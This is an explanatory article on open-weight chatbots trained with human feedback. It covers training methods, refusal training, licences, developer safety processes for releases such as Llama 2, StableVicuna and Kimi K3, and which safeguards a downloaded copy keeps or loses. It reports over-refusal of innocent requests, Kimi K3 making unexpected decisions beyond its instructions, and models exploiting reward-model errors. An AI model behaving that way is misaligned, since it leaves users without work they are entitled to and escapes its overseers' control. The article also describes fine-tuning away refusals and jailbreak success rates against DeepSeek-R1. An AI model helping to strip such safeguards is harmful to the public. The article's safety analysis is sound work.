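# Open-weight release of chatbots trained with human feedback, and how it is governed

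## Training with human feedback and publishing the weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Since 2023, several developers have published chatbots this way: Meta with Llama, China's Alibaba with Qwen, OpenAI with gpt-oss, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, with OLMo. People run these models on their own machines, adapt them to their work and publish the modified versions. Many of the best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, are available only as hosted services, where the company keeps the parameters on its servers and sends back answers.

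The difference matters for safety because developers train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the parameters can retrain it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could train the published models to stop refusing, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Governments, developers and researchers disagree about how much this risk should count against publication.

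### Weights and the base model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of small computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeated correction, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights after a mistake so that the model's next attempt is a little better. Nobody writes the model's knowledge in by hand, and the finished product is a file of numbers. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre processor. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

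The first and longest stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and trains it to predict the next one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining its 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, while everything that followed took about nine days. It estimates the computing cost at $2.75 million.

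The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the technique, gives a real example. Given the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006, the base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied the name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute made by training the same model further, named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

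### Teaching by comparison

Instruction tuning begins the change from the first kind of answer to the second. The developer trains the base model on example conversations, with special markers around each turn. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the developer corrects only its predictions in the answers. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, while Tülu 3 used about a million.

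Instruction tuning teaches by imitation, which is a poor way to convey that one acceptable answer is better than another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) conveys exactly that. Annotators read a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. From many such picks the developer trains a second network, the reward model, usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model altered so that it outputs a single score. Training minimises this loss:

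$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\text{preferred}}$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_{\text{rejected}}$ is the other one. The function $r$ gives the reward model's score for an answer to that prompt. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turning the score difference into a probability. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the difference between two items' scores determines how often a judge prefers the first.

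Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 3 and another a score of 1. The difference is 2, and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the first answer about 88 times in 100. The loss is about 0.13 if the annotator chose the first answer and about 2.13 if the annotator chose the second, and the larger loss produces a larger correction. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Reward scores therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but they don't show that any of those answers is good or safe.

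Next the developer lets the chat model write answers to a fresh set of prompts, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The chat model in training, $\pi$, is treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the instruction-tuned model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Increasing it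 keeps the chat model closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to increase the reward.

Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a chat model trained on reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on simpler algorithms for RLHF, notes that without the penalty the model's text loses coherence. In practice, developers apply the penalty to each token. If tuning raises a token's probability from 5% to 50%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers the reward by 0.23 points.

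### How much of this is still RLHF

Few recent chat models follow the InstructGPT sequence exactly. One reason is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers introduced in May 2023 and which does without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which means that the ideal tuned model $\pi^*$ takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that the total is 1. Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward through the probabilities of the two models. A developer can put that expression into the comparison loss and train the chat model on the preference pairs directly.

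The other new method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and the result serves as the reward in place of human preferences. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in January 2025, used about 5% as much computing time for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Lambert's figures. That share has been growing since. For Olmo 3.1 Think, a later version of the Allen Institute's model, this stage alone ran for four weeks on 200 processors.

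Published models combine these methods in different orders. Olmo 3 went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training (all training after the base model) changes inside a model, lists five releases in sequence for the Swiss model Apertus 1.5: base, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind its reasoning model o3. Developers have also moved towards preference data generated by other models, so less of the feedback comes from humans. Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training". "RLHF chatbot" is therefore partly a historical label, but it still fits because nearly all these models go through some stage that rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, and all the methods change the same weights.

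### Refusal comes out of the same process

The formulas treat safety and helpfulness the same way. Annotation guidelines direct people to prefer an answer that declines to help with a crime, just as they favour the better recipe when the prompt is about a cake. For Llama 2, Meta had annotators choose between two answers and add a separate safety label. It then trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used both to tune a single chat model. According to Lambert, early work of this kind showed that RLHF could make a model both helpful and harmless, but it also produced models that refuse innocent requests, which he treats as a form of over-optimisation. A model that learns from examples when to refuse will wrongly refuse some prompts and wrongly answer others.

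Refusal training is the part of tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, regardless of the algorithm. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

The exact solution given above multiplies the probability of each answer by a positive factor, so tuning can make a harmful answer rare but not impossible. Suppose a starting model complies with some harmful request nine times in ten, and a reward model scores every refusal 2 points above every compliant answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, ideal tuning cuts the odds of compliance by a factor of $e^4$, about 55, and the tuned model still complies in roughly 14% of attempts. With $\beta = 0.25$, it complies in about 0.3%. These numbers are only an illustration, and real training never quite reaches the ideal solution, but the general result holds.

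Refusal training changes a model's weights without adding a separate safeguard. The tendency to decline lies in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so further training can change it. A hosted service can add a separate safeguard, such as a program that filters requests before they reach the model. Training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning. Developers use it to produce chat models, and a hospital or law firm may use it to fit a model to its own documents. Fine-tuning is ordinary and mostly benign, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports numerous open-weight models that people have fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

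Researchers disagree about how much ability lies behind a chat model's refusals. One influential paper proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning merely selects a format for conversation. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but he rejects the hypothesis as a general account because reinforcement learning on a base model can raise its scores on a range of reasoning tests. On either view, training a published model to refuse a question does not erase its knowledge of the answer. If the hypothesis were right, refusal training would be a thin layer over knowledge the base model already had. Lambert's view implies that the chat model may be more capable than its base, so a person who removes the refusals would get those added abilities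 as well.

### What exactly a developer publishes

Developers use "open" for several kinds of release. An open-weight release includes the model's parameters and need not include anything else. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the established definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must release the code for processing the data, training the model and running it, along with enough detail about the training data for others to understand and recreate it. The data itself may stay private, because some developers cannot lawfully share theirs. This was the most disputed part of the definition. Bengio and colleagues report continuing disagreement over which components must be released for a model to count as open source. The Allen Institute applies a stricter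 standard, "fully open", which requires publishing the data, the code and the intermediate versions of the model.

The licence governs what people may do with the released files. Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences written for software. They let anyone use, change and redistribute the material, including commercially, on little more than the condition that they keep the legal notices. Some developers instead write a custom licence, often with a list of forbidden uses. Meta's licence for Llama has such a list in its acceptable use policy, which is one reason the Open Source Initiative disputes Meta's description of Llama as open source.

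A third distinction concerns which model the developer publishes. The four families differ on all of these points.

| Model | Training data published | Licence | Base model published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | No | Custom, with forbidden uses | Yes, beside the chat model |
| Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) | No | Apache 2.0 | No |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | No | Apache 2.0, plus a usage policy | No |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute) | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Yes, with intermediate versions |

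Only Olmo 3 has a good claim to be open source as the Open Source Initiative defines it. Qwen and gpt-oss have permissive licences that let people do almost anything with the weights, but their developers have not disclosed the training process. OpenAI also attached its own usage policy to gpt-oss, although the licence itself contains no restrictions on use.

The last column may matter most for safety. The first Llama, released in February 2023, was only a base model, so it had no refusal training to remove. With Llama 2, Meta began publishing chat models alongside base models, which meant releasing one version trained to refuse some requests and another without that training. The safety training in the chat version protects only the people who use that version. Alibaba and OpenAI withheld the base models of Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss, so anyone who builds on those releases starts from weights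 that have already been through post-training. The distinction between base and chat models has also become less sharp. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and worked reasoning into the last part of Olmo 3's base training, so even the base model was trained on some of what an assistant does.

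## Developer safety processes and releases made without them

A developer safety process is everything a developer does to find and limit harm, from choosing the training data to withdrawing a model that turns out badly. Refusal training is one part of it. Companies divide the work differently and some skip parts, but the same stages recur often enough to serve as a checklist.

### From data filtering to withdrawal

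The developer first filters the training data, removing texts on dangerous subjects, such as the engineering of pathogens, so that the model learns little about them in pretraining. Safety tuning follows and includes refusal training. In red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave, and the developer uses what they find to tune it again. Dangerous-capability tests measure how much the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. A high refusal rate can't replace these tests, because refusal training doesn't remove dangerous abilities. The developer uses these results to decide whether to release the model, in what form and to whom.

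The remaining stages begin once people use the model. External safeguards are controls outside the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a check on who is opening an account. Monitoring means watching for misuse, and incident response is how the developer responds to it, such as by closing an account or adding a filter. Withdrawal means switching the model off.

A company that runs a hosted service can do all of this, and it can also fix problems it missed earlier. If red-teamers overlook a weakness, monitoring may catch it, and the company can then repair the one model that all its customers use. A company that publishes the weights loses most of this ability to fix problems after release. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, sorts the measures available for open-weight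 models into three groups.

The first group of safeguards is built into the model itself and includes filtered training data, tuning designed to withstand later modification, and marks in the weights that help investigators trace a copy. Every copy of the model carries these safeguards, although the Institute warns that users can still undo the tuning cheaply. The second group is software that developers publish beside the model, such as content filters. Anyone can switch it off, but the Institute still thinks it is worth having because it prevents accidents, stops unskilled misusers and gives other companies something to build into their products. The third group consists of procedures: audits with full access to the weights, documentation, staged release, checks on who receives the model, halting downloads, and deciding not to publish.

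Several of these procedures are weaker versions of what a hosted service does. A developer can vet people before giving them the weights, as Meta did with the first LLaMA, but it can't supervise them afterwards. It can offer a model as a hosted service for some months, watch how people use it and publish the weights later, but after publication it can see little of how the model is used. To withdraw a model, it can only stop further downloads and offer a safer replacement, and nothing on the Institute's list repairs copies that people already have.

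The Institute rates data filtering and full-access audits, both done before a model is released, among the most important measures. It describes its ratings as the best guesses of its technical staff. In a full-access audit, testers modify the model as a misuser might and measure the result. OpenAI did this itself before it released gpt-oss.

### Three meanings of "outside the process"

A release described as "outside" a safety process may fit any of three situations. In the first, a community project with no safety organisation trains a chatbot and publishes it. In the second, a company that has a safety process publishes a model's weights, and can no longer apply its filters and monitoring to the copies or withdraw them. In the third, someone fine-tunes a published model and republishes it without repeating the original developer's tests.

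Safety work is missing for a different reason in each situation. Volunteers may not have the money or people for months of red-teaming. A company that publishes its model's weights has chosen to give up the later stages, whatever it did before. When somebody retunes a model, the original tests still exist, but they were run on a model with different weights. A rule requiring every developer to run safety tests would burden volunteers most, and it would not affect retuned copies unless it also covered the people who make them.

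The three situations also overlap, which is already clear from the first RLHF chatbots that anyone could download.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers and their rules

OpenAssistant was a volunteer effort, organised around the non-profit LAION, to build an open chatbot in the style of ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed through a website. They wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of conversations, then labelled and ranked one another's answers. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The project published it with several chat models, including a version of Meta's LLaMA trained through the whole RLHF sequence.

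The project relied on written rules and volunteer moderators. Anyone writing as the assistant had to warn users about the dangers of high-risk topics such as medicine and chemistry. Contributors could not encourage violence or give people who seemed to intend self-harm information that could help them do it. Kilcher and colleagues based the approach on informed consent. They preferred that the assistant explain risks rather than refuse whole categories of requests, though it was still meant to decline illegal or highly inappropriate requests.

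Contributors who wrote prompts were told not to make requests that the assistant could only refuse. This rule was sensible for collecting useful conversations, but it probably worked against safety, because a model learns to refuse from examples of refusal and the rule discouraged contributors from writing prompts that would produce them. Meta, by contrast, instructed its Llama 2 annotators to write such prompts.

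Moderation made the data less toxic. Kilcher and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector over 74,781 messages and compared those removed by moderators or the community with those that remained. The average score for sexually explicit content was 1.39% among the removed messages and 0.18% among the rest, and the removed messages also scored higher in the other categories. Even the removed messages scored low on average, partly because moderators also deleted text for poor grammar or factual errors.

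Kilcher and colleagues say that the models' answers followed the contributor guidelines closely, but they give no figure for this. Their benchmarks tested language understanding, conversation and programming. The main text of their paper does not describe any red-teaming or dangerous-capability tests.

OpenAssistant's reward model also learned from the preferences of a particular group of contributors. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A small number of very active people wrote a large share of the messages. Kilcher and colleagues name both facts as likely sources of bias. They also suspect that RLHF improved their models less consistently partly because they trained the reward model on rankings of answers written by people, whereas OpenAI trained InstructGPT's on rankings of answers written by its own model. This difference could also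 matter for safety, since a reward model that has only seen human answers has not been trained to mark down the mistakes a chatbot makes.

The project was open about this. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the models may behave unsafely, recommend them for academic research only, and ask researchers to investigate safety and bias before using them for anything else. They also mention that others could add filters around the models. This is good documentation by the standards of the UK AI Security Institute's list, but anyone could download the models without following the advice.

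### StableVicuna, a retuned model with an untested safety effect

StableVicuna followed at the end of the same month, April 2023, according to the edit history of its download page, CarperAI's *stable-vicuna-13b-delta* (2023). CarperAI is a non-profit group that works on RLHF, and the company Stability AI supported the project. Meta had trained the base model, LLaMA, and another team had tuned it on conversations to make Vicuna. CarperAI then trained Vicuna with further instruction tuning and RLHF.

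Stability AI announced StableVicuna as "the first large-scale open source chatbot" trained with RLHF. The model was trained with RLHF, but it was not open source. Its licence forbids commercial use, and the download contained only the differences from LLaMA's weights, so users also had to apply to Meta for the original weights. Whether it was first is hard to judge, because OpenAssistant was doing the same work at about the same time and supplied part of StableVicuna's training data. It is safest to call StableVicuna one of the earliest open-weight chatbots trained with RLHF.

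The model did receive some training on avoiding harm, through preference data that others had collected. Its reward model was trained on three collections of preferences. One of them, 160,800 comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, covers both helpfulness and harmlessness and makes up about 31% of the total. Stanford's collection, on subjects from cooking to philosophy, makes up another 67%, and OpenAssistant's comparisons make up the remaining 1% or so. So at most a third of the comparisons concerned avoiding harm, and probably far fewer, because part of Anthropic's collection is about helpfulness.

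CarperAI did not check whether this made StableVicuna safer. Its model card, *StableVicuna-13B*, states that "We have not performed any studies" of how the tuning data affected the model's behaviour and toxicity. Developers rarely disclose this, and it is useful because it tells users that the work was not done. In an earlier announcement, however, CarperAI had called RLHF an essential step towards models that are useful and safe enough for the public. RLHF can teach a model only what is in the comparisons, and without a test afterwards, developers cannot know how much of that the model learned.

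The documents also disagree on smaller points about one of StableVicuna's instruction datasets. According to the model card, OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the dataset, which has 400,000 prompts and responses. Stability AI's announcement attributes it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and gives its size as 437,605.

StableVicuna fits two of the three situations, because it was a community project and it retuned somebody else's model. But it is a poor example of retuning that reduces safety. LLaMA had no refusal training to lose, so CarperAI may well have added some caution. Retuning a chat model that has already been safety-tuned, by contrast, could undo the original developer's safety work.

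CarperAI's release also shows how little a developer can achieve by withdrawing a model. CarperAI offered a hosted demonstration alongside the weights. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face later listed the demonstration as paused, with no reason given, but the weights could still be downloaded there. Even if CarperAI removed the weights, copies already downloaded would still work.

### What Meta did for Llama 2-Chat

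Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023 with a far more detailed account of its safety work. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) covers most of the stages before a release, including one that Meta chose to skip.

Meta did not filter the pretraining data, apart from leaving out certain sites with a lot of personal information. Touvron and colleagues give three reasons: a model that has read hateful text is better at detecting it, heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people, and models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples in safety tuning. A detector rated about 0.2% of the documents it examined as likely to be toxic.

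These reasons have some force, but they apply much more to offensive language than to dangerous knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's later case for filtering is based on texts about biological threats and cyberattacks, and the argument about detecting hate speech doesn't apply to those. Meta's decision also created a problem specific to open-weight release. Users of a hosted service only interact with the tuned model, but Meta published the base models too, so Touvron and colleagues have to warn people to do significant safety tuning before deploying them.

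The safety tuning had three steps. Annotators first wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and safe answers to them. After a few thousand of these, Meta moved to RLHF with a separate reward model for safety. In the last step, called context distillation, the model answered difficult prompts with an added instruction to be safe and responsible. Meta then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction, so that the caution became part of the weights. Because the instruction sometimes made good answers vague, Meta used the more cautious answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

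Touvron and colleagues also tested the effect of the safety data. They trained six versions of the model on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, and varied the amount of safety data from none to all of roughly 100,000 examples. Safety scores rose with each increase, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Meta's own reward models produced the scores, so the experiment measures how well the model learned Meta's standards and can't show whether those standards were right.

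More safety data produced more false refusals, meaning refusals of innocent requests. The rate was about 0.05% on ordinary prompts. It was much higher on 210 prompts that Meta chose because they look dangerous but aren't, such as one asking for the recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the 0.05% figure clearly false and adds that nobody can fully patch a published model. Touvron and colleagues concede that the tuning sometimes goes too far. The dispute over the figure is partly about which prompts to count, because early users who went looking for silly refusals wrote prompts much more like the 210 than the ordinary ones. The post is right about patching, since any improvements Meta made to later versions would not change the copies people already had.

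For red-teaming, Meta brought in more than 350 people over several rounds, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Early versions sometimes called a request inappropriate and then fulfilled it anyway, a fault that Meta says it later fixed. Touvron and colleagues measured progress by how many successful prompts one expert could write in an hour. For the smallest model, that number fell from 1.8 to 0.45. An expert could still get a violating answer, but it took a little over two hours instead of about 33 minutes.

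The dangerous-capability tests get much less space in the paper. Meta tested whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and Touvron and colleagues report that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". This is plausible given how weak models were in 2023, but the paper gives no method or result that a reader could use to check it.

The violation rates come from a separate evaluation, in which raters judged answers to about 2,000 provocative prompts on a five-point scale. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it broke the safety rules. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat broke them in 4.45% of cases. Falcon, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, had a slightly lower rate of 3.88%, but it tended to answer in a sentence or two, which left less room for harmful or helpful content. Touvron and colleagues caution that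 the rules were Meta's own and probably favoured Meta's models. More important for an open-weight release, the raters judged the models as Meta tuned them, so the rates don't describe retuned copies.

Meta published models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but held back the 34-billion-parameter one because it lacked time to red-team it sufficiently. Red-teaming was therefore a condition for release, at least for that model. Meta also supplied example code for input and output filters, a guide to responsible use and an acceptable use policy. After release, safety depended on whether users adopted these measures. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that such licence terms are hard to enforce, and mention allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

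Interconnects' early review of the release, *Llama 2*, found no sign that Meta had published the reward models or preference data it used to make the model safer. People who retuned Llama 2 could see how Meta had done this but could not repeat the process with Meta's own materials.

Llama 2-Chat is the clearest case of a company's safety process ending at publication. Meta carried out every stage before release except data filtering, which it rejected. After release, it could offer only advice, sample code and better successor models.

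### Kimi K3 and the date set in advance

Three years later, the models are much larger, and developers sometimes publish much less about their safety work. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced its model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and immediately offered it as a hosted service. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the full weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) confirms that the company published them that day.

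In staged release, as the UK AI Security Institute describes it, the developer monitors the uses and effects of each stage before going on to the next. Moonshot AI's release resembled this in that a hosted period came before publication of the weights, but the company fixed the publication date in advance. It said it needed the interval to settle technical details with the companies and volunteers who would run the model. It may also have watched for misuse during that time, but its launch post gave no condition under which it would have withheld the weights.

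Most of the post covers what K3 can do in programming, research and office work, with long notes on how Moonshot AI ran each benchmark. It does not describe data filtering, refusal training, red-teaming or dangerous-capability tests. Moonshot AI left further details of training and evaluation to a technical report, which it published with the weights.

One of the three limitations in the post does bear on safety. Moonshot AI trained K3 for long and difficult tasks, and the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it encounters a small problem or an unclear instruction. The company calls this "excessive proactiveness" and advises anyone who needs firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions. The warning is useful, but it leaves the safeguard to the user, and someone who builds a product on K3 without reading the limitations section won't know to add it.

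NVIDIA's catalogue entry for K3 lists the size, collection and labelling of both the training and testing data as undisclosed. Moonshot AI's model card calls the licence the Kimi K3 License, while Lv reports that it is a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. K3's cyber abilities were far behind those of the leading models in an independent British test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

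K3's size accidentally provides some protection, because few individuals have the hardware to run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more specialised processors. But many companies have that hardware, and their customers can use K3 without owning it. Each company decides which filters to run, so the same weights may come with strict external safeguards from one provider and none from another.

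K3 is hard to place among the three situations. Moonshot AI is not a volunteer project, and a company able to train such a model could afford to test it. It may have a safety process much like Meta's that it didn't describe at launch, but a user can't tell from the launch post.

### Reading the gaps

A developer may have done safety work without publishing any documentation of it. Companies may keep test results private because they are commercially sensitive, or because a detailed account of a weapons-related test could help someone build a weapon. For example, the UK AI Security Institute notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering harmful pretraining data, but that the public doesn't know the details of their methods or how well they work.

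A good record at one release also doesn't carry over to the next. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta had released its newest open-weight models, the Llama 4 series, without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework doesn't commit Meta to publishing one. They also found that the French developer Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but nothing on further capability testing. Their main complaint is that where a safety framework exists, outsiders cannot check whether the company followed it.

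Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 7,902 projects on Hugging Face and found that those which documented evaluations were also much more likely to document risks. Among 789 projects from the site's largest competitive leaderboard, however, the high performers were less accountable. A strong benchmark score is therefore no reason to assume that a developer did careful safety work. The study relied on documentation to measure both evaluations and attention to risks, so it doesn't show how often developers test a model without reporting it.

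Users can't learn which safeguards to add from testing that is kept private, so for them it has much the same practical effect as no testing. The difference matters a lot when judging a developer, so the table distinguishes the two. "Not described" means only that the document named in the first column doesn't describe the work. The last column lists what the developers say they left undone.

| Release and document | Safety work described | Not described | Developer says it did not do |
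|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, paper (2023) | Contributor rules, moderation, toxicity check of the data, warnings to users | Red-teaming, dangerous-capability tests | Collect rankings of its own models' answers |
| StableVicuna, model card and announcement (2023) | Preference data partly about harmlessness | Red-teaming, dangerous-capability tests, monitoring | Study how tuning affected behaviour and toxicity |
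| Llama 2-Chat, paper (2023) | Safety tuning, red-teaming, violation rates, a model held back, sample filters | Method and detailed results of the weapons tests | Additional filtering of pretraining data; sufficient red-teaming of the 34-billion-parameter model |
| Kimi K3, launch post (2026) | Warning that the model may exceed its instructions | Data filtering, refusal training, red-teaming, dangerous-capability tests, monitoring | Nothing stated |

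## Safeguards that a downloaded model keeps or loses

A person who downloads a chat model gets its built-in safeguards, such as refusal training, with the weights, but external safeguards work only where somebody runs them.

### One request on a hosted service and at home

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to write an email that imitates a bank and collects passwords. On a hosted service, the person needs an account, which the company can refuse to open. The company's input filter then checks the message. If the message passes, the company adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the model writes an answer, which may be a refusal. An output filter checks the answer. The company also keeps a log and can close the account if it notices a pattern of such requests. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic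 banned and reported accounts in 2026 after people used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

On a private computer, the same request goes straight to the model. The model may still refuse, but the person can ask again as often as they like, and the developer never sees the attempts. If a model refuses nine times in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one compliant answer in ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, about 65%. The odds are the same for the hosted model, but the company logs the failed attempts and can act after the second or third.

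A downloaded model loses its external safeguards but keeps its refusal training until somebody changes the weights, which can be easy to do. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, overstated the loss when he told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone".

| Safeguard | In a downloaded copy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Kept | It shaped what the model learned |
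| Refusal training | Kept | It lies in the weights, which users can change |
| Resistance to hidden instructions in emails or documents | Kept | Also a trained behaviour |
| System prompt | Optional | The user writes, changes or deletes it |
| Companion filter model | Optional | The user must install and run it |
| The developer's own input and output filters | Lost | They run on the developer's servers |
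| Account checks and bans | Lost | The user needs no account |
| Logs and misuse monitoring | Lost | The developer can't see the conversations |
| Repairs made after release | Lost | They don't reach copies people already have |

### Filters, instructions and hosts that blur the line

Some developers publish a companion filter model, a second and usually smaller model that checks the chatbot's inputs and outputs. In 2026 the French company Mistral released one called Shieldstral. It screens text and images against rules written in plain language, and Mistral claims it performs as well as models seven times its size, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anyone can download Shieldstral's weights, but it is still an external safeguard because the chatbot works just as well without it.

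In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) agree with the UK AI Security Institute that such filters are worth publishing even though users can easily disable them. A shop that runs a customer-service chatbot has good reason to install one, although someone writing fake bank emails does not.

A downloaded model keeps its tendency to obey the system prompt, because that comes from training. The prompt's text is separate from the model, and on a private computer the user decides what it says. Moonshot AI's advice to put boundaries in Kimi K3's instructions relies on the model's tendency to obey. Those boundaries can protect a user from the model's mistakes, but they can't protect other people from the user, who can remove them.

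Third-party hosts run published weights on their own servers, sell access, and choose their own external safeguards, which complicates testing. Anzen Research audited Kimi K3 after its weights came out, and warns that some of the audit's refusal figures measure the host's behaviour as well as the model's. The audit's results on misalignment and persuasion also differed several-fold between two test configurations. A refusal rate for K3 therefore means little without the name of the host and its settings.

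### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek offers its reasoning model R1 both as open weights and as a hosted service. It is one of the few developers to have published safety results both for the model alone and for the model with the service's filter. The peer-reviewed account is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature. The company's longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the detailed figures.

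R1's built-in safeguards came from a safety reward model, which DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. The reward model scored R1's whole response, including the reasoning that R1 writes out before its answer. DeepSeek used this reward, along with one for helpfulness, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage. It found that longer use could lead R1 to exploit errors in the reward models.

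Some models in the R1 family did not have this training. DeepSeek also published R1-Zero, which it rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. It published several smaller models too, which learned by imitating R1's output and had no reinforcement learning of their own. The safety results for the full model may therefore not apply to a small "R1" that someone downloads to run on a laptop.

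DeepSeek calls the external part its risk control system. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, the system sends the conversation and eleven written safety rules to another DeepSeek model, V3, and uses V3's verdict to decide whether to retract the answer. Harmful requests that contain none of the listed words never reach V3.

To test both versions, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It then combined questions from this set with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the answers into unsafe answers, refusals, and safe answers that engaged with the question and pointed out the risk.

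| Test | R1 alone: unsafe | R1 alone: refused | With filter: unsafe | With filter: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 25.2% | 5.6% | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| Questions with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

On DeepSeek's own questions, the filter removed about two-thirds of R1's unsafe answers to direct questions and 95% of those to jailbreaks. The first of V3's eleven rules is to check for signs of manipulation, which may be one reason the filter worked better on jailbreaks. The results on the left-hand side of the table apply to people who run R1 at home without a filter.

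The filter also blocked some safe answers. On the direct questions, unsafe answers fell by 16.7 percentage points and refusals rose by 21.7, so safe answers fell by 5 points.

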